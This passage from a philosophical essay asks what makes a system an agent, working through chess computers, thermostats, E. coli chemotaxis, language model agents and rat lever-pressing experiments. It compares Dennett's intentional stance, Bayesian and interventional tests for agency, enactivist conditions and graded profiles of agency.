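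This is a good argument that there is something objective to find, but it is less clear that it is belief. Dennett thinks the pattern in behaviour is beyond serious doubt, but he considers the further claim that a matching pattern of states inside the head produces it plausible but unproven. The standard theory of action needs something like this further claim, because on that theory beliefs and desires cause what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory ascribe mental states only to things that have the right internal states with the right content. A chess computer could therefore meet Dennett's test for having beliefs without meeting theirs.

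### Thermostats and lookup tables

Dennett's test may be too easy to pass. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that even thermostats have beliefs. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle says he asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, that the room was too cold, and that the temperature was fine.

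Dennett accepts the thermostat as an intentional system, but only as the most degenerate case. Its states are barely about temperature, since the same device could regulate the depth of water in a tank or the speed of a train. To give it richer beliefs, an engineer would have to add more ways to detect the cold, such as an eye that could spot shivering occupants, and more ways to respond to it, such as buying fuel. Each addition makes the device less suitable for other jobs, until its states could hardly be about anything but heating this room. Dennett sees no point along the way at which real belief begins.

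In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests a stricter test, the unity condition, under which a goal must unify behavior that the underlying mechanism does not. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. These episodes share a goal but are unlikely to share a physiological explanation. A simple thermostat closes the same switch by the same mechanism every time, so ascribing a goal to it unifies nothing further. This test is better than counting successful predictions, because ascribing a goal to a thermostat yields many of those. The chess computer is harder to classify. Its captures, retreats and sacrifices look as varied as an animal's foraging, but a single search procedure may produce all of them.

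A hypothetical computer that stores a good reply to every possible sequence of moves, and looks up the next one, poses a problem for any test based only on behaviour. It would play as well as a real chess program, and we could predict its moves equally well from the intentional stance, but it would never compare two moves. The American philosopher Ned Block used a conversational machine of this kind to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence.

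Dennett's remarks on "combinatorial explosion" suggest a reply. A slight increase in what a system has to handle can multiply its internal complexity many times over, so no system of a feasible size could work by lookup alone. If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, the table needs about 590 trillion entries just to answer her tenth move. Success across a wide domain is therefore good evidence that a system uses something other than a table. Success in a narrow domain is not, since chess programs do use complete tables for endgames with only a few pieces. The reply defends the test as a practical guide to what is inside a machine, but not Dennett's stronger claim that predictability is all there is to belief, which would still imply that the table had beliefs if anyone could build it.

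### Searle on derived intentionality

Searle's (1980) objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* applies to chess programs that really do calculate. He argues that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of them. If following the rules doesn't give the man understanding, Searle says, running a program doesn't give a computer understanding either.

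On this view, a computer can still have derived intentionality, as words on a page do. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, applies the distinction to a chess computer, which has at most intentionality that depends on that of its programmers. A pattern of voltages stands for a bishop because people have decided that it does. Saying that the machine wants to protect its bishop then describes how people interpret the machine.

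Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Dennett instead attacks the distinction between original and derived intentionality. The thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler. A person's belief that the boiler is on is likewise about the one in her own cellar, rather than its twin on a distant duplicate of Earth, because of how she is connected to her surroundings. People have so many connections to the world that almost no other world would fit those connections, but Dennett considers this a difference of degree from the thermostat.

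The reply works better for a robot with eyes and ears than for a chess computer, whose only contact with the world is the moves it receives and produces. Much of what makes its states about chess seems to come from people. But Searle's position is hard to apply to any other machine. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* he allows that machines can think, since brains are machines, and requires only that a thinking machine have causal powers equal to the brain's. Until someone identifies those powers, nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

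### Explanatory success as evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but changes its role. List, a philosopher in Munich, thinks that a system's capacities are real and not a matter of interpretation. If the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what her ability consists in. (Intentional agency is also one of his three conditions for free will.)

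The lookup table is less of a problem on this reading, because List could treat it as a case of misleading evidence and keep the test. But evidence for one explanation is weaker when another explains the facts equally well, and the chess computer can also be described, without mentioning choice, as a system that passes from each board position to the next by a fixed rule. Because this explanation is available, and by some standards simpler, List declines to regard the computer or the thermostat as an agent that makes choices. He would be more willing to regard an AI system as one if it were so complex that explaining it without goals and beliefs was practically infeasible.

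However, what is feasible depends on who is explaining. The chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to explain from their design. If agency is as real as List says, better tools for reading programs can't turn an agent into a non-agent, though they might show that it never was one. He also concedes in a footnote that someone who needs the program's objective function to state the fixed rule may not have eliminated choice. His conclusion about the chess computer is therefore less secure than the one about the thermostat.

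### Five good moves in a row

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of explanations into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually picks the best action for that goal. An observer begins by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, then updates on the system's behaviour by Bayes' rule:

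P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every chess position has 30 legal moves, one of which is best. Under the device hypothesis, the machine moves at random, so it plays the best move with probability 1/30. Under the goal hypothesis, it is trying to win but often errs, and it plays the best move with probability 1/2. Each best move it plays therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the goal hypothesis by 15, and five in a row multiply them by 15^5, or 759,375.

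The figure is large partly because the rival explanation predicts the moves so badly. A better rival is a device that follows a few rules of thumb, such as taking any undefended piece, and finds the best move a third of the time. Against this rival, the same five moves favour the goal explanation by only 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tested the device hypothesis more fairly in their experiments. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal, while a device could react to its last move and to whatever lay in front of it. The odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device when it ran in circles. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, it was still classified as an agent,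 because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, it was classified as an agent only if the agent hypothesis allowed for changes of goal.

The observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. The four goals it could consider did not include avoiding the walls, which is a goal one might ascribe to the triangle. The result therefore depends on which goals and devices someone thought to include.

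### When someone has the code

Suppose the chess program is deterministic and somebody obtains its code. She can then predict every move with probability 1. For the five moves above, that probability is 2^5, or 32, times as high as under the goal hypothesis, and 30^5, or 24.3 million, times as high as under random play. The first ratio at least doubles with every further move.

Predictive accuracy alone can't decide whether the machine is just a device. If it did, the machine would be just a device, but so would every other deterministic program, however intelligent, and so would human beings if Nozick's Martians could predict them.

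Orseau and colleagues give a partial answer. In one version of their theory, a device whose description is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so longer descriptions start with less weight. A device that lists the five observed moves after the event predicts them perfectly, but the list takes about 24.5 bits, which cancels everything it gains over random play. The chess program is much longer than the statement that the machine is trying to win. If the difference is a million bits, it may take up to a million moves, or 25,000 games of 40 moves each, for the code's better predictions to make up for it. This is another form of Dennett's idea of a real pattern, in which the goal is a short description with errors and the code is a long one with none.

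The comparison makes the goal hypothesis look better than it is, though. "It is trying to win" doesn't predict a move until somebody works out the best one, and that takes a strong player or another chess program. Orseau and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They don't penalise agent descriptions for the computation that planning requires, so if they penalise device descriptions for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest an extra penalty on agents to compensate. If they penalise only length, the opposite problem arises. A general planning program with a goal attached is itself a device, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount of length. The line between agents and devices therefore depends on how descriptions are penalised as well as on the machine. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability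 subjective.

The code is less of a problem for Dennett, because he never required that ascribing a goal be the best way to describe the machine. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two people who bet on the same series of data. One uses a simple rule that makes many errors, the other a complicated rule that makes few, and both get rich. By the same reasoning, the chess computer is still an intentional system even for a programmer who could predict its moves without ascribing any goals to it.

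The code matters more for List, since it is a rival explanation. But what the code contains seems more important than how well it predicts. The machine selects moves by their expected results if its code generates possible positions, scores them and picks the move that leads to the highest score, but not if the code is a table of replies. Reading the code therefore gives better evidence of how the machine chooses than five good moves could.

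### Changing what the moves do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds two faults with the approach of Orseau and colleagues. First, when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is so simple that ascribing a goal to it cannot shorten the description. Second, an observer who considers only what a system actually does may mistake a coincidence for a purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposes instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition a firm is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

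Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Experimenters could then put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depends on the choice's consequences. Experimenters could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, and then it should aim away from the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, uses experiments like these to identify which variables are a system's decisions and which are the goals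 those decisions serve.

The test doesn't compare predictions, so having a machine's code doesn't count against its being an agent. We can even apply the test to the code. Suppose the rules of chess change so that the player who is checkmated wins. A program that takes the rules as an input and searches for winning moves would play differently. A lookup table or a program with the old rules built in would keep making the old moves. The test can therefore give different verdicts on two machines that play ordinary chess identically, which seems right.

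Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in the same way. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they generally count the training process as an agent but not the finished program, which has stopped learning.

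Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass again. A printer considered together with its engineers would pass, because the engineers would have redesigned it if paper worked differently, though the obvious agents here are the engineers. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Searle's followers say something similar about the chess computer, but about meanings rather than goals.

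### Which system, and which goal

Ascribing goals to a system also requires deciding what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. A detailed model treats these as two agents with different goals, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains only one agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. It suggests that Dennett's stance could be used to choose frames by how much they help us predict or explain. But it doesn't define a frame mathematically or prove its main claim.

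*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) tries to specify when the intentional stance will work for language model agents (language models connected to tools and memory). It proposes a profile of how an agent handles context, interaction history, different kinds of input, revision of its plans within a session, and knowledge of its own state. On this view, ascribing beliefs helps only if the agent scores highly on context and history, and ascribing desires helps only if it is good at revising its plans. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who ascribe beliefs and desires to high-scoring agents predict them better.

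Even where the intentional stance works, it may not single out one set of beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is part of a line of research on what it means mathematically to treat a system as if it were an agent. Earlier work in this line assigns beliefs about the surroundings to each internal state of a system, and accepts the assignment only if the beliefs change in response to new information as Bayes' rule requires. This test is more demanding than watching five moves because it constrains what happens inside the machine. Yet the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways.

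The chess computer's five good moves fit the goal of winning, but they may fit the goal of winning as quickly as possible, or of choosing whatever move a stronger program would choose, just as well. If the five moves are equally probable under each of these goals, then by Bayes' rule, observing them doesn't change the odds between the goals. To tell the goals apart, one has to find a position where the best move depends on which goal the computer has.

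## A swimming bacterium and agency without thought

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning six to eight stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, or "run". When the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" and ends up facing a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about one second on average and covers about 35 micrometres, while a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. When nothing attracts the cell, it moves in a random walk.

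The cell can't steer towards sugar. It gets there by changing how long its runs last, through a mechanism that Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar.
2. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active, so it switches on fewer copies of a messenger protein.
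3. The messenger makes the motors reverse, so less of it means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
4. Other enzymes slowly modify the receptors until they cancel out the effect of the sugar.

The delay in the last step gives the cell a short memory. Its receptors respond to the difference between the concentration now and a moment ago. If the concentration stays the same, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate.

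Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell can only swim straight towards the sugar or straight away from it, at 30 micrometres a second. If runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second, the cell swims 45 micrometres towards the sugar, then 30 micrometres back. Allowing for a tumble after each run, it gets 15 micrometres closer every 2.7 seconds.

An observer who says that the bacterium wants sugar will predict its movements quite well. But it is hard to believe that it has the kind of desires that the standard theory of action requires, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Kim Sterelny's suggestion that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour just as well as a desire can. Still, a bacterium that swims seems different from one that a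 current carries along.

### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to explain this difference without mentioning beliefs or desires. They begin with a description they expect to be uncontroversial, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they draw three conditions for what they call minimal agency.

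The first is individuality, which means the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp together as a "workplace", but nothing about the objects themselves makes them a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whose own boundary would need another observer, and so on. A bacterium doesn't need an observer to define its boundary, because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

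The system must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. This can't just mean that the system supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, because a diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern their interaction, then

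dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third adds that, during some period T, the agent's state changes p, which is a part of Q. The diver's leg muscles do this when they move the diver from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often has to choose which quantities to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables. So their account still relies on an observer here, which they wanted to avoid.

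The last condition, normativity, is that the activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in her body but serve no goal of hers. A planet's motion doesn't meet the condition either, because a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium meets it because its parts keep breaking down, and it will die unless it takes in the material and energy to rebuild them. Some chemicals are therefore good for it and others bad, regardless of what anyone else thinks.

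In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network, supports another, and would run down without the network. The network also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help to keep it going. A bacterium meets this definition when it swims towards sugar. The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, so the same cell can be an agent in one respect and not in another. If useful substances seep through its membrane, the cell benefits without doing anything, like a kitten kept warm by its mother.

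### Why machines fail the test

People built the chess computer, decided which parts belong to it, and gave it the goal of winning. If it loses every game, it is in the same condition as before. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else fixed. An agent has to benefit or suffer from what it does, in a way that affects whether it can carry on.

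Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models. They find no individuality, because a model does not maintain itself. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware underneath. They find no normativity either, because the model's goals come from training objectives that people chose. They are less strict about asymmetry. A model only responds to prompts, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and adding memory, planning and tools gives it more influence over its own later behaviour. A language model agent therefore comes closer than a plain chatbot to meeting the asymmetry condition, but no closer to meeting the other two.

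Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check, which they take as further evidence that models have no norms of their own. This evidence is weak, because they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. Their better argument is that nothing is at stake for the model when it gets something wrong.

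This argument belongs to enactivism, a school that explains minds through the activity by which living things sustain themselves. One can set it out as follows:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if failure makes a difference to the system itself, as opposed to the people who use it.
2. Failure makes such a difference only if the system has to keep itself going and might not manage to.
3. Present machines do not keep themselves going.
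4. So present machines have no goals of their own.

The conclusion resembles Searle's view that a computer has only the meanings people give it. But enactivists say more precisely what is missing, so one can check whether a given machine has it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the definition to require metabolism, and infers that artificial systems can't have even minimal agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also points out that the definition's three conditions don't mention being alive. A network of habits that sustains itself through use might qualify as an agent, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that roboticists try to build one.

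### Does a goal need something to lose?

The bacterium is itself a difficult case for the enactive argument. In experiments published in 1969 (discussed in Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo's 2010 paper *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*), the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolise and ignores some that it can. Certain mutants no longer swim towards a chemical that they can still metabolise. On this evidence, the cell responds to whatever binds to its receptors, whether or not it is useful as food.

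A bacterium that climbs a gradient of a useless chemical is following a rule that evolved by natural selection, so it looks rather like a machine with a fixed function. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, where they say that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the agent if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole. In their list of examples, the bacterium that passes their test is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

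Later findings give them some support. Other researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, although Adler had reported that it ignores glycerol. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the attraction to that chemical but not to others. Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell with no sensors, which tumbles more often as its metabolism produces more, and so tends to stay where it is well fed. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a later comparison of the two mechanisms, reports evidence that both may operate in *E. coli*. But a cell could climb the same gradient with either mechanism, so it would be surprising if its status as an agent depended on which one it used.

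Enactivists could relax the requirement so that swimming only has to help the cell survive in general. It probably does, since Colin and colleagues report that the strongest attractants of a given chemical type are often the ones that bacteria prefer to consume. But then evolution built the cell's norm into a separate mechanism, and it is less clear why an engineer couldn't do the same. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* notes that artificial microswimmers can now follow chemical gradients too. Unlike the bacterium, they don't need what they find, but that may show only that they aren't alive, not that they don't act.

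Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, replies more directly that AI systems already meet all three conditions. Their hardware or software distinguishes them from their environment, they use computing resources to affect it, and they pursue goals such as reducing error. This doesn't answer Barandiaran and colleagues, because programmers supplied those goals and an observer could have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

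A better reply is that a program that learns by trial and error can acquire goals that nobody wrote into it. An enactivist will say that somebody still chose what to reward, but Barandiaran and colleagues allow that people get some of their norms from society, so long as the individual internalises them and is affected by success or failure. A model in training meets something like this condition, because each error changes its parameters and patterns of behaviour persist in it because they worked.

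The enactivist can answer that the training algorithm, not the model, makes these changes, and that they stop when training ends. The first point depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, generally count the training process as the agent.

The test may also assume from the start that agents are alive, since the systems that most clearly pass it are all organisms. Dung thinks that a theory of agency should leave it to research to discover whether artificial systems can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that theirs does, but their second premise is still open to doubt. Imagine two copies of a language model agent. One has to earn the money for its own servers and stops running if it can't pay, while the company that owns the other pays its bills. If both send the same email to a customer, it would be odd to say that only the first one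 acted. An enactivist might object that even the first copy doesn't rebuild its own parts. But the example suggests that having something to lose has more to do with whether things can go well or badly for a system, which matters for its status as a moral patient, than with whether it acts.

Barandiaran and colleagues make a good case that their conditions are sufficient for a simple kind of agency, but they have not shown that every agent must meet them.

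### Dung's five dimensions

Some philosophers avoid having to choose a single test by treating agency as a matter of degree. Dung describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is aiming for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them despite disturbances. Dung understands "aiming" as Dennett does, so a system has a goal if ascribing one helps us predict, understand or control it. All living things have this to a minimal degree, and so does a chess engine. A higher degree requires goal-directed control, which means choosing an action by working out what it leads to and how much that is worth.
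- **Autonomy** is functioning without deliberate intervention from outside. A system has a minimal degree if it can start its own behaviour, as all animals and some game-playing programs can, and a high degree if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy** is affecting the world in pursuit of a goal without somebody else as an intermediary. Dung's minimal examples are animals and goal-directed robots.
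- **Planning** is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. The minimum is a *learned* sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be useful for reaching another, as in scrub jays and programs trained by reinforcement learning.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons. For Dung it is enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals.

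Dung applies some of these dimensions to bacteria, chess engines and chatbots himself. The table fills in the rest from his definitions.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess engine | Chatbot without tools | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal, or high if it compares outcomes | Minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None | None | Minimal, once it has a task |
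| Efficacy | High | Low | None | Low, sometimes high |
| Planning | None | Some, if it learned to plan | Little | Some |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed | Disputed |

Some of the scores are strange. The bacterium does well on efficacy because it acts on the physical world without human help, which is all that Dung's highest level requires. Dung says that the first three dimensions are less useful for comparing animals. A chess engine that searches twenty moves ahead by rules its programmers wrote gets no credit for planning, while one that learned to look two moves ahead gets some, because Dung holds that planning adds to agency only if it is flexible. But the first engine's choices may be just as sensitive to the position on the board as the second's.

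His remarks about chatbots need updating. He wrote that ChatGPT starts to act only when someone prompts it, and that an unaugmented language model produces only text, so a person has to carry out whatever it suggests. He also said that a chatbot can't plan far ahead if it carries nothing over between conversations. The point about unaugmented models still holds, but developers now routinely connect models to web browsers, programming consoles and stores of notes, and in 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent. Such a system can break a task into steps, carry them out and check the results without a new instruction each time.

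A language model agent's score for autonomy is harder to settle, because a person usually sets its task. If being given a task rules out autonomy, then an employee who works only on what her manager assigns might seem to have none at work. Dung could reply that the employee is able to start tasks nobody gave her. Whether a language model agent ever does the same may depend on how its developers have set it up.

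Other profiles use the same names for different properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares systems including AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and ChatGPT 3.5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On its autonomy scale, a system at the lowest level can do one automated task, and a system at the next level can do a range of them. A program that initiates its own moves but plays only one game would therefore be autonomous by Dung's definition but at the lowest level of this scale.

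### Longin's middle ground

Longin also thinks that agency comes in degrees, but he arranges them on a single scale. Agency as the standard theory understands it is at the top, and he thinks no current AI system has it, because none has mental states that arise within the system itself. Minimal agency is at the bottom, and he thinks all current systems have it. Neither notion can distinguish a humanoid robot from diagnostic software, so he looks for levels in between.

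Longin's main candidate is what Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call a minimal theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe without fully understanding belief. The idea comes from research on young children and apes. In Longin's version, a system has to link the movements it observes to goals, encounter an object within a field of awareness, register where it is, and act on what it has registered even if the object has since moved. He argues that ordinary rule-based and learning programs don't qualify, and that even programs designed around "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" don't, because they don't attribute goals to the things they observe.

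This is an odd condition for being an agent. The infants who watched a circle jump over a block were recognising agency when they linked movement to a goal, which is different from exercising it. A solitary animal could hunt, hide and build a nest without working out what another creature was trying to do. Longin's idea that there are levels between a bacterium and a deliberating adult is plausible, but he needs a different ability to mark the middle one. He mentions another possibility, animal agency, which involves a body, some kind of subjectivity and simple intentional states.

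Any two systems can be ranked on a single scale, but a profile can leave some pairs unranked. For Dung, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. On the scores above, a language model agent has more agency than a chatbot without tools. But neither the bacterium nor the chatbot has more agency than the other, because the bacterium starts its own movements and the chatbot is better at planning.

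### What a profile leaves open

Even with a profile, we can still ask whether something is an agent at all, just as we can ask whether someone is tall although height varies by degrees. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) allows for this by setting a threshold on each of its dimensions, with intermediate and advanced levels above it.

Dung says that a system is not an agent if it falls below the minimum on any dimension. He also thinks that the other four dimensions presuppose goal-directedness, so whether a system is an agent depends only on whether it is minimally goal-directed. He counts the bacterium, the chess engine and the chatbot as agents, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues count only the bacterium. The profile can't settle this disagreement because Dung's minimum for goal-directedness is Dennett's test, which enactivists reject.

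Whether Dung has changed the question depends on what he wants the profile for, and he allows two readings. On the pragmatic reading, the profile is a concept meant to help researchers compare systems and think about their risks, and it need not capture any independent fact about what agency is. This replaces the original question, though perhaps with a more useful one for someone deciding how closely to supervise a system. On the metaphysical reading, the profile's usefulness is evidence that it describes what agency really is. But a profile could be useful because it records five things worth knowing about a machine, even if they don't add up to a single property.

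A profile also doesn't show whether a particular behaviour is an action. The bacterium has the same five scores whether it swims towards sugar or a current sweeps it along. The definition of minimal agency distinguishes these cases because it applies to one kind of interaction at a time. Likewise, someone could know all five scores of a language model agent without knowing whether it sent a particular email in pursuit of its task or because of a software fault.

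## A learning program that acts for a goal or from habit

A rat may press a lever in order to get food, or only because pressing has been rewarded in the past. Psychologists call the first goal-directed control and the second habitual control, and Dung requires the first for a high score on his dimension of goal-directedness. A rat under either kind of control will press while the lever works and the food is good, so experimenters have to change one of those conditions to tell the two apart.

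In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and gave a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats were allowed to press again, but without receiving any food, those averse to the food they had pressed for pressed less than the control group.

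This procedure is called outcome devaluation. A general loss of appetite can't explain the result, because both groups had developed an aversion to one food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing now produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. The natural explanation is that they had separately learned that the lever produced this food and that this food was no longer worth having, and then combined the two.

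*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a follow-up that Adams published in 1982. Adams devalued the food after rats had made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as if they still liked the food. So the same movement can be goal-directed early in training and a habit later.

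Repetition is only part of the explanation. In other experiments, rats stayed sensitive to the food's value through long training if they could always choose between responses that led to different foods. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. After about ten clips of each, the experimenters made one cartoon boring by repeating it. Children who had always seen both icons together then preferred the icon for the other cartoon, while children who had seen only one icon at a time did not. Training had lasted about six minutes, which is hardly long enough to form a deep habit.

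### Belief as well as desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned tests like these into criteria for intentional action in animals. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson 1995) restates their argument and defends it against two critics, Allen and Bekoff. Heyes and Dickinson hold that we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action comes from a belief about what it will bring about and a desire for that outcome, combined rationally. The criteria use the belief and desire of the standard theory of action, in a form that researchers can test on animals that can't talk.

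Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters leave the food alone and weaken the link between pressing and getting it, a procedure called contingency degradation. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of the link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose food arrives 5 per cent of the time after a press and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenters add free food until it also arrives 5 per cent of the time without a press, ΔP falls to 0, and an animal that presses to get food has no reason to continue. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* reports an experiment in which mice could no longer get food by pressing, and food instead arrived at random about every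 80 seconds. After eight days the mice pressed significantly less, but they visited the food tray as often as before, so they still wanted the food.

An animal has to pass both tests because it could pass the first for a simpler reason. Animals approach places and objects that they associate with food, and do so less when they dislike the food, even if they have no idea what their movements cause. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats that, after treatment with the drug MK-801, still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed insensitive to a change in what their response did. Attraction to things associated with food may explain why they still responded to its value. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, therefore require that devaluation affect behaviour through the link between action and outcome.

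Pigeons provide a clear case of failure. A pigeon that has learned that a visual signal comes before food will peck at the signal. If experimenters then withhold the food whenever it pecks, the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies out. Once the bird stops pecking, food follows the signal again, which restarts the pecking. Heyes and Dickinson show one bird going through the cycle twice in 40 trials.

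Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that its response brings food, because food arrives often enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the timing of the pecking doesn't fit this explanation. The bird starts pecking again after trials on which it held off and got fed, and those trials should have taught it to hold off.

The pigeon also shows why they distrust behaviour that looks sensible. Pecking at signs of food usually works in the wild, so evolution could produce it without giving the bird any beliefs about pecking. An intentional explanation therefore needs evidence from situations where an action no longer has its usual effect. This is more demanding than Dennett's test, since ascribing a desire for food would predict the pigeon's behaviour well almost everywhere except in the laboratory. It is closer to the test Kenton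 and colleagues propose for machines, which also changes what an action does and checks whether the system adapts.

### Why failing is weaker evidence than passing

An animal can fail these tests for reasons other than habit. Dickinson and Dawson found that a switch from hunger to thirst makes rats work harder for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they have previously had both while thirsty. A rat without that experience may fail the test even though it acts on its desires. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, and recommend their criteria as a practical guide.

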